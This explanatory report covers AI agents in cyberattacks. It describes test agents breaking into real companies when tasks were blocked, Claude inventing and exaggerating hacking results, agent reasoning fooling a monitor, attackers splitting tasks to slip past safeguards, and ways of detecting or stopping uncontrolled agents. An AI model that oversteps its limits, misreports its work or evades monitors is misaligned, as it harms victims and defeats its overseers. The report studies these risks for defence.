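| April–July 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise | No | Under 4 months | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; access to one company's database |
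| April–July 2026 | Anthropic, research model | Hacking exercise | No | Under 4 months | Access to one company's application |
| May 2026 | Google, Gemini | Hacking exercise | No | 2–3 months | Access at three companies; reportedly nothing taken |
| By July 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Hacking exercise | No | Knew by late July | Reported changes to one company's systems |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI | Hacking exercise | No | Knew by late July | One real website exploited |
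| August 2025 or 2026, and May 2026 | Anthropic, Claude | Internal tests | No | At most 14 months | 20 incomplete visa applications |
| 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Example tasks on web pages | Visits only | 72 days | False murder tip, caught by a spam filter |

AISI took about three days to notice its agents' attacks on real people, which is faster than in most of these cases. The victims were no better than the developers at noticing. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only on 7 October, nine days after Anthropic found it.

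Claim 3 held because nobody was watching the runs live, not mainly because the agents acted too fast for people to intervene. Each of Anthropic's seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions but published its package only after about 1,400, and it spent most of the time in between trying to open an account. If the actions were evenly spaced, someone had at least seven hours to stop it. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner.

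### Blocked tasks and open doors

Many of the agents misbehaved when they could not do their assigned tasks. Opus 4.7 and the research model could not reach their simulated targets, the early Opus 4.6 could not abort, and another Claude model could not use its practice form. These cases resemble the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but some of the obstacles were trivial and normal in office work, such as a fee for data or a map that is awkward to use.

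The agents needed little skill to get in. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Gemini guessed one password and found other credentials that were publicly available. These break-ins therefore didn't require the strong version of claim 1, in which agents defeat well-defended systems. An agent that tries thousands of targets, as the research model did, will probably find one that is poorly secured.

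Isolation failed in all the hacking exercises in the table, but unlike in the Hugging Face incident, the agents did not have to break out. These failures are also simpler to prevent, because a developer can check whether a test machine has internet access before starting an exercise and can give a fictional company a name that no real company uses.

Nearly all the known cases come from testing or training. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where people don't tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The form submissions and the access tokens are harder to dismiss, because those tasks had nothing to do with hacking. In one Australian case from ordinary use, an assistant exploited a gym's booking system for its user. Whether that supports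 claim 2 or counts as misuse depends on what the user asked for.

### Why the cases do not add up to a rate

Doctors call a set of reports like this a case series. It can show that something happens and suggest causes, but it has no comparison group and usually no count of the people who stayed healthy.

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Claude could have reached the internet in all of these runs, but Anthropic does not say how many had an open connection. In AISI's tests, where every agent had an open connection, 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AISI also counted failed attempts and most of its cases involved Mythos 5. Still, the gap shows that a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents had the opportunity.

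The cases are also not independent, because all the hacking exercises in the table came from Irregular. In August, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Meta and Google have since made disclosures too, but the common source makes them weaker evidence of such a pattern. The exercises show that models from four developers will attack a real company when an exercise accidentally leads them to it, but they reveal much less about how often other testing firms make the same mistake.

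Developers also choose what to disclose. Google knew about its case in July but confirmed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that the incident had caused no harm and that its safety measures had worked. Most of the cases in the table are Anthropic's, partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, so ranking developers by known incidents would penalise the developer that searched most thoroughly. On 9 October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new government task force, told companies to disclose such incidents immediately. It did not specify a penalty, according to PJ Media.

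Outside investigators can correct some of this. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's four break-ins, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that METR's 5 November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation.

Other cases may have gone undetected. Large searches for such cases depend on AI models, and an agent's reasoning can mislead the model that reviews it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's claims that it was in a simulation, and about 50% when Anthropic removed those claims. Agents that customers run on their own computers may leave no transcript with the developer. A victim who finds a stolen password in use would probably suspect a human thief.

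## Attacks in which people leave the hacking to AI

Some human attackers choose a target and leave most of the break-in to AI agents. This is misuse rather than loss of control, so it is not evidence for claim 2, that agents break in unasked. But these attacks show how well agents do against organisations that are trying to keep them out, which most cyber ranges cannot show. They also show what agents still need from the people who run them.

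### An espionage campaign with human approvals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

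The operators entered a target, and their software divided the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude, so that each task looked harmless by itself. The operators also claimed to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on one system after another and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. The operators had to approve three steps: the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

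Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it does not say what counts as a unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person for 5 to 20 minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is roughly 3 to 5%, which is lower than the 10 to 20% implied by the overall estimate, presumably because that estimate includes setting up the campaign.

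The percentage is a poor measure of who was in control. In many older attacks, a simple scanning program sent nearly all the requests, but people still controlled the attack. People spent only minutes on approvals in GTG-1002, but those approvals determined whether the attack went ahead.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it said it had obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Later models score much higher in hacking tests, but their reports are not necessarily more truthful.

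Critics objected that Anthropic gave outsiders little evidence to check. Security companies usually publish technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses and fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can look for the same intruder. Anthropic published none, named no victims and did not explain how it had traced the group to China. Some of these omissions may have ordinary reasons, since victims often want to remain anonymous and the group mostly used freely available tools, whose fingerprints would not have identified it.

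Readers have to take Anthropic's word for most of this account, and the company had a commercial interest, since it used the report to recommend AI for defence. Anthropic also admitted that Claude invented results, which makes the account more credible because it reflects badly on the company's own product. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic describes, but the 80 to 90% figure is a rough estimate that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

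### The theft of Mexican government records

A much smaller operation apparently stole a great deal of data from the Mexican government. In February 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude against several government agencies for about a month, starting in December 2025. Gambit had found records of the hacker's conversations with the model. Claude at first objected to the requests but later complied. The hacker also asked ChatGPT for help.

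According to Gambit, the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the figure cannot be a count of living taxpayers. Among the supposed victims, Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied a breach. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, which supports the claim that someone misused Claude but does not show how much they stole.

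The hacker in the Mexican case directed the work through a conversation, whereas the GTG-1002 operators mostly left Claude alone between approvals. The Mexican case is therefore better evidence that AI can greatly extend what one person can do than that agents can work without human direction.

### Turning patches into attacks

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in September 2026 that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, the group announced in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic attacks had crossed a "significant threshold". It had found a program called exploit_agent, connected to several language models, on a server that the operator had left open to the internet.

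The program relied on patches being public. Anyone can compare software before and after a patch, and the changed lines often reveal the flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that exploit_agent continuously made such comparisons for popular website software, wrote exploits and launched them at sites that had not installed the patch. Nobody had to approve individual attacks.

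Flaws that a software maker has already patched are easier for an AI to find than zero-days, because it can study the patch and the maker's notes instead of searching the whole program. An attacker can therefore automate this work without a model that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold.

It is less clear how well exploit_agent worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected or establish that the program's exploits led to the thefts. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, was more definite in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, describing it as the first case her team had identified in which an attacker automated everything from finding a flaw to gaining access. But Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and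 launching exploits* (2026) reports that a note on the server called exploit_agent a "pilot", so some of the stolen data may have come from other methods.

Many exploits written by AI also fail. After the patches for the PHP flaws came out in October, hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online. Defenders have to spend time checking them, but they are less of a problem for an automatic attacker, which can try an exploit on a website, see whether it works and move on.

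The phrase "without a human in the loop" describes only the steps between the patch and the attack. Someone had set up exploit_agent and given it access to language models, and its records suggested a particular focus on French media, entertainment and education websites. Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge only in the following three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google sells protection against such attacks and advertised it in the post where it declared that *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*.

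Attackers do not have to build such a system themselves. On 13 November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool in which AI agents carry out several stages of a break-in. Attackers had used it since at least August against targets including banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Google found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. These traces help defenders who monitor their systems, but are of little use to a small company that does not.

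### An attack that failed at one company and worked at two others

In December 2026, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, reported an attack by an agent whose operator wanted access to frontier models. The agent was looking for credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to such models. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) dates the attacker's first accounts to between 24 and 28 October.

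The agent began quietly, but on 2 November it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, and Perplexity's agent platform alerted the security team. The attacking agent guessed at thousands of file names, tried to gain more rights and repeatedly changed accounts and network addresses. It got no credentials or private data. The probing stopped within a week of the first large wave.

Perplexity then found the attacker's server, which was so badly secured that anyone could read more than 10,000 of its files. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the files showed the attacker was using Cairn, a free tool for testing security. In one campaign, a single agent gave itself 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours and worked on up to 14 at a time. Perplexity counted 37 times when the agent concluded that an approach was a dead end.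 The agent later returned to 19 of these approaches and used what it had learned to try something else.

All this effort achieved nothing at Perplexity, because the company's checks blocked every approach the agent tried. More attempts improve an attacker's chances only if there is a way in, and the agent found one at two other companies. The first had deleted a customer's credential from its code, but the credential still worked and remained in the code's history. The agent used it to take control of that customer's workspace. The second company had left a management system for a demonstration exposed to the internet. The agent logged in and installed a program that contacted the attacker about 1,000 times over 15 hours.

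According to NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026), none of the three campaigns reached its goal. At the first company, the agent obtained temporary cloud credentials, but they did not include permission to use Bedrock. The same article reports that Perplexity warned the other two companies on 4 November, while the intrusions were still under way.

Perplexity is the main source for this account and had an obvious interest in making its defences look good. Its description of the other two break-ins comes from the attacker's files, so that part is probably more reliable than the praise for its own product. The case suggests that a very persistent agent using fairly ordinary methods can do well against neglected systems and badly against ones with basic protections.

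### Five cases in Switzerland

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity reported the country's first attacks with AI agents. Every attack it knew of had succeeded, according to inside-it.ch's *Cyberangriffe mit KI: 100% Erfolgsquote in der Schweiz* ("100% success rate"). Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said there had been five confirmed attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five had targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those had succeeded. The agency did not explain why the count had changed, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

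Schütz reported no major disruption, and nobody had identified the attackers. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* reports that the targets included providers of electricity, water and telecommunications. The Hacker News mentions these sectors only as examples of what Switzerland regards as critical infrastructure. This difference matters less than how far the agents got, because an intruder in an electricity company's office computers may still be far from reaching the equipment that could cause a blackout.

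Four successes in five attacks is a poor estimate of how often agents succeed. Even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The sample was probably not random, because companies are more likely to notice and investigate an attack that works, and the agency might never hear of many failed attacks on other Swiss companies.

There were also few cases compared with ordinary attacks. Swiss operators of critical infrastructure reported 164 attacks in the first six months after reporting became compulsory in April 2025, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland recorded 164 cyber attacks in last 6 months*. That is about six a week, so three more would be hard to notice.

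Other governments have seen similar attacks. Italy's national response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had interrupted online services. It found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing passwords and credentials left in code. These reports make it less likely that the Swiss agency mistook ordinary attacks for something new, but none of the three agencies describes damage close to a catastrophe.

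### What 289 reports can show

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a public dataset of attacks in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026, before the Perplexity and Swiss cases became public, it contained 289 reported attacks since January 2023. AI ran 25 of them on its own, ran 67 semi-autonomously, and assisted a human in the other 197.

The dataset gives each report one of three evidence grades:

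- Confirmed (146 reports): the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence, such as recovered prompts or the AI company's own records.
- Strong (110): a credible security company or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it.
- Suspected (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

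The grades cover only whether the attackers used AI, not how much the AI did or how much harm resulted. A claim can be graded "confirmed" even if nobody outside the investigation has checked it. Anthropic's records of GTG-1002 would meet the definition, despite the objection that outsiders had little to check. Only 57 of the 289 reports have two or more independent publishers.

The totals have risen quickly, especially for attacks in which AI did some of the attacking itself:

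| Year | Reported attacks | AI worked alone or semi-autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

These are counts of published reports, as the dataset's creators point out, and they could rise even if the number of attacks stayed the same. If there were 1,000 such attacks every year, and investigators recognised and reported 1% of them in one year and 8% in the next, the dataset would grow by 10 reports in the first year and 80 in the second. Interest in AI attacks has increased, and companies that sell protection have a reason to publish reports of them.

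Another problem is that each entry is one operation, whatever its size. In August 2026, attackers used language models in a campaign against hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Such a campaign would count once, as would a single phone call with a cloned voice. The dataset includes many frauds like the phone call, in which nobody broke into a computer. A single disclosure can also produce several entries. All five entries for February 2024 describe state-backed groups' use of ChatGPT, which OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed on the same day.

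Reports also overrepresent careless attackers. Google and Perplexity got their information because attackers had left their servers open, and Gambit found the Mexican hacker's conversations. If an attacker is more careful, investigators might not be able to tell an agent from a fast human with good software. The true number of AI attacks could therefore be much higher than the number in the dataset.

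The growing share of attacks in which AI did the hacking is somewhat better evidence of change than the totals, because a general rise in reporting would not affect it. But reporters may also have become more interested in autonomous attacks. As late as March 2026, Google's incident-response company Mandiant wrote that it did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The dataset and the warnings from three governments support the view that such attacks became more common during 2026, but the dataset cannot show how common they are.

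### What agents would have to do without people

Choosing a target is probably easy to automate. The GTG-1002 operators chose their own targets, but a program like exploit_agent can attack whichever websites have missed a patch, and OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face themselves. Human approvals would be even easier to remove, since an operator could let the software continue without them. Checking results is harder to automate, because an agent can test whether a password works but may be unable to judge whether a stolen document is important.

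Money matters mainly because it buys computing power. In September, Google named the cost of good models and powerful computers as one of the main barriers for attackers. Many attackers avoid this cost by stealing access. Mandiant investigated cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges on a victim's account in one day. At the $3 an hour per chip assumed earlier, $100,000 would pay for the hundred servers in the botnet example for almost two days. Attackers have also run their agents on a victim's cloud computers. One such campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out, and stole thousands of credentials.

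An agent could do the same without a bank account, so lack of money might not stop it. But stolen access tends not to last, because the victim may notice the bill and the provider can cancel the credentials. In the worst cases Mandiant saw, the charges reached $1 million before someone stopped the abuse, which would take ten days at $100,000 a day. One botnet made millions of requests to AI models with leaked credentials, but lost its access after about 24 hours. To survive for months, agents would have to keep finding new victims faster than old ones cut them off. They could also use downloadable models, as exploit_agent partly did, but they would still need computers to run them.

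Agents already keep trying, as the one at Perplexity did, but staying in a network for months is a different skill. GTG-1002 appears to have handed some of its access to other teams for longer operations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state groups still have an edge in long, targeted operations. GTG-1002's agents also depended on Claude, so Anthropic could stop them by banning the accounts, but it could not take back any access the group had already passed on.

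Misuse that starts with a person in charge could still leave agents running unsupervised. If police arrested the operator of a program like exploit_agent but missed one of its servers, the program could keep turning new patches into attacks until its access to the models ran out or the hosting company closed the account over an unpaid bill.

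## The record of defence: patching, detection and rules

Claim 5 is that defenders fail to stop the agents before the harm is catastrophic. No known break-in by agents has come close to a catastrophe, but many defenders were slow to notice the break-ins. Defenders can fix flaws before agents find them, or they can detect the agents and shut them out. They are better at detecting and shutting out intruders than they were ten years ago, but have recently become slower at fixing flaws.

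### The race to install patches

Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately to the software's maker. By convention, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker releases one sooner. This gives users time to install the patch. But a patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, as it did for exploit_agent. Slammer spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier, and WannaCry through one that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier.

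The latest figures for each stage mostly describe 2025:

| Interval | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a serious flaw to patch (average, flaws found by Mythos Preview) | 2 weeks | None |
| Patch to first attack (mean) | −7 days | 63 days in 2018 |
| Detection of a flaw to complete patching (median) | 43 days | 32 days a year before |
| Break-in to detection (median) | 14 days | 146 days in 2015 |

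The figures for attacks and break-ins come from Google and Mandiant. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the negative number means attacks now begin, on average, before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the 2018 figure for comparison. The mean covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few very early attacks can pull it down. If attackers first used three of ten flaws 60 days before the patch and the other seven 16 days after it, the mean would still be about −7 days.

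The patching figures come from a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that these organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median patching time of 43 days probably leaves out flaws that nobody had finished patching, so the true figure may be higher. Verizon's data end in October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was before the surge in AI-assisted flaw-finding, so the share of flaws fixed was already falling when the surge began.

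Suppose a researcher reports a serious flaw in the accounting firm's file-sharing software on 1 March, the maker releases a patch on 15 March, and the firm installs it 43 days later, on 27 April. An attacker with average timing starts using the flaw on 8 March, so the firm is exposed for 50 days. If the attacker gets in on 8 March and the firm takes 14 days to notice, it finds out on 22 March, five weeks before it installs the patch. Installing the patch on the day of release would reduce the exposure to seven days, but it would not remove an attacker already inside.

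Suppose 10,000 firms use software with a security flaw, and every 43 days half of those still vulnerable install the patch. About 9,500 would still be vulnerable three days after the patch's release, and about 2,300 after 90 days. An agent that could write an exploit within hours of the release would have many targets.

CISA (2026), the American government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies in June to fix the most dangerous flaws first, partly because AI may leave less time between a patch and an attack. It ranks flaws by whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. According to CyberScoop, an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies had until 7 December 2026 to start meeting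 these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. A three-day deadline would shorten the accounting firm's exposure from 50 days to ten, but the order does not apply to private companies.

Patching faster is also expensive and risky. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (2026) cites an estimate by IBM and Red Hat of the cost of fixing a hypothetical flaw in 285,000 business applications. Fixing each application separately would take 20 hours of work and cost $2,500, for a total of 5.7 million hours and $712.5 million. An untested patch can cause an outage, as Clayton suspected at the National Security Agency.

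Detection has improved more than patching. SecurityWeek reports that the median time to detection has fallen from 146 days in 2015, although it rose slightly in 2024 and again in 2025. According to Kutscher, 52% of victims in Mandiant's 2025 cases detected the break-in themselves, up from 43% in 2024. Spies are much harder to find. The median was 122 days for a group of cases that includes both spies and North Koreans who got jobs under false identities. An agent that tried to stay hidden might last as long as they do, whereas the agents in Hugging Face's systems lasted less than three days.

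### Whether better flaw-finding helps attackers or defenders

Both attackers and defenders can use AI to search for software flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) argued that in some kinds of conflict, more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. The paper called this offensive-then-defensive scaling and suggested that the search for software flaws may follow this pattern.

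A simple model shows why. Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each have a chance *q* of finding any one of them, independently of each other. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can use only the flaws that it alone has found:

usable flaws = N × q × (1 − q)

When both sides search very little, the attacker finds few flaws. When both search very thoroughly, the defender has already removed almost everything the attacker finds. The attacker does best in between. If the defender fixes only a share *f* of what it finds, the number becomes N × q × (1 − fq). With 100 flaws, the results are:

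| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

Better searching eventually helps defenders only if they also fix what they find. The model probably underestimates defenders in one respect, because two sides using the same AI will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender that searches first can remove many of them before the attacker starts. However, an intruder may need only one flaw, and in that respect the model overestimates defenders.

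Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to help attackers by making more attacks profitable. If a tailored attack on a small company costs $5,000 in skilled labour and would bring in $2,000, nobody would try it. But if an agent can make an attempt for $10 and succeeds 1% of the time, each attempt brings in $20 on average, so the attacker makes a profit. Small organisations that relied on not being worth the effort would lose that protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument applies less well to them, because many of them run software that nobody is searching for flaws or fixing.

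### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a model of similar ability. Within a month, the organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity.

Partners that controlled their own code could fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because Mozilla has paid staff and can send updates directly to its users.

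Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can use and change, and which often depends on volunteers known as maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
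| Flaws patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Over this period, Anthropic reported 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are recent and others are duplicates or mistakes that need no patch.

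The number of real flaws is also in dispute. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Outside security firms later reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. But a flaw counted as confirmed even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer saw no reason to fix it.

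Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public register. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he found that 1,654 were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and maintainers had publicly fixed only 217. Anthropic's count of 629 patches may be higher partly because maintainers released some fixes without announcing them. Garrity noted that attackers were using almost none of the flaws, which could mean that the programme found them in time or that many were of little use to attackers.

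The experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, fits both views. In April he said that curl had stopped receiving worthless AI-written security reports and was getting a growing number of very good ones, nearly all made with AI. In November he received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed low-severity flaws.

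Part of the difference may be that Anthropic now sends many reports without outside review. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once. This speeds up Anthropic's reporting but gives maintainers more to check, and few have time to spare. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* cites a study in which 11 of 23 critical projects had only one or two maintainers. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those running large projects estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were AI-generated or low quality, and burnout had become their main worry about AI-assisted work. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

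More checking before a report goes out would help maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Including a tested patch with each report would save more work, though maintainers would still have to check that it didn't break anything, and users would still have to install it.

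Glasswing has probably made some of the most important software safer. It has also found many flaws that remain unfixed, and another model of similar ability could find many of them too. For most open-source software, the programme still fits the right-hand column of the table above better than the middle one.

### Recognising an agent that nobody controls

Patching cannot stop an agent that has a stolen password or is already inside a system. Defenders have to recognise such an agent before they can stop it. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 signs that outsiders might look for, most of which would require new monitoring.

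The most promising sign of an agent is traffic to the computers that run AI models. A frontier model needs specialised chips, which a few cloud companies control, and an agent has to contact the model every time it decides what to do next. Unusual traffic to these companies could therefore reveal an agent even if it had spread its activity across many hijacked machines. The cloud companies are best placed to see this traffic, but they generally do not look for AI systems beyond human control. The method would also miss an agent that ran a small model on the hijacked machines themselves. In the Hugging Face case, the model ran on OpenAI's own systems, so only OpenAI could have used this sign.

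An agent's behaviour can also be revealing. It may do far more than its task requires, or use the skills of a state intelligence service for a trivial purpose. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, hundreds of agents attacked a company to pass a test. Investigators can also compare what an agent tells its operator with what it does, or search conversations that users have published for signs of deception. Bollinger and colleagues consider inhuman speed a weak sign because it is easy to mimic, but it exposed the agent at Perplexity.

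False alarms are a serious problem because agents beyond anyone's control are presumably rare. Suppose one agent in a million runs without authorisation, and a detector flags 99% of these agents but also 0.1% of legitimate ones. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Investigators would need several independent signs before they cut off anyone's access.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their methods on a real incident, and that public information alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would receive data from cloud companies. Without such data, an agent that spreads to new infrastructure would be hard to spot from outside.

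### Stopping it once it has spread

The easiest response is to stop the computers that run the model. A developer or cloud company can do this within minutes if it knows which jobs to stop, and the main drawback is that it interrupts legitimate work. Companies can also cancel stolen credentials, but they have to find all of them.

Hijacked machines are harder to deal with, but police have experience with ordinary botnets. In 2023, the FBI took over the traffic of Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, and sent the machines a program that removed the malware. This worked because Qakbot depended on central servers. The same approach could work against agents that depend on a few servers, but not against copies that each run their own model.

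In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer considered more drastic responses to agents that had spread around the world. One is to release other AI programs that hunt down the agents or compete with them for computing power. These programs would have to enter computers without the owners' permission and keep up as the agents adapted to them. They might also escape control.

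Another option is to shut down the internet worldwide. Many governments and network operators would have to act together while losing their usual means of communication. Agents could keep running on machines they already controlled and reconnect afterwards. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion a day. If a shutdown cut this by a third, the loss would reach $200 billion within two days, about as much as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would cost.

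The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. Each explosion would affect only one region, and some protected computers would survive. The explosions could also leave whole countries without electricity and start a nuclear war. Vermeer concluded that the existing technical options might not work against a rogue AI that had spread globally. Defenders therefore have a much better chance while the agents still depend on a few computers whose owners can switch them off.

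### OpenAI's changes after the break-in

OpenAI published a plan in August, most of which aims to contain agents or detect them early. High-risk agents must now run in separate virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around each sandbox and an independent layer around the whole group of computers. This makes claim 4 less likely to be true, because an agent has to defeat several barriers before it can spread. OpenAI also uses its own models to look for weaknesses in these barriers.

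To address claim 3, the plan expands the automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff saw evidence of a break-in and decided that they did not need to stop the run.

Under the new deadlines, OpenAI must notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert, and staff must decide what to do within another 30. Meeting those deadlines on 19 July would have stopped the runs about 100 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded.

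To address claim 2, OpenAI is training its models to respect limits and be honest about what they have done. It is also changing the graders that reward break-ins and plans to set thresholds for how serious misbehaviour can get before it stops a training run. The plan does not make the models worse at hacking, so claim 1 becomes more likely with each new model.

Many of these measures were unfinished in August, and OpenAI's own committees were responsible for reviewing them. The barriers still had gaps a month later, when an agent got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI says staff can now stop training immediately in such a case. This is an improvement on July, but it still depends on monitoring to detect the misuse.

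### What the law can require

Laws can require companies to follow some of their own rules, which they could otherwise abandon when inconvenient. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The law allows fines, whereas the Super Intelligence Force's disclosure order has no stated penalty.

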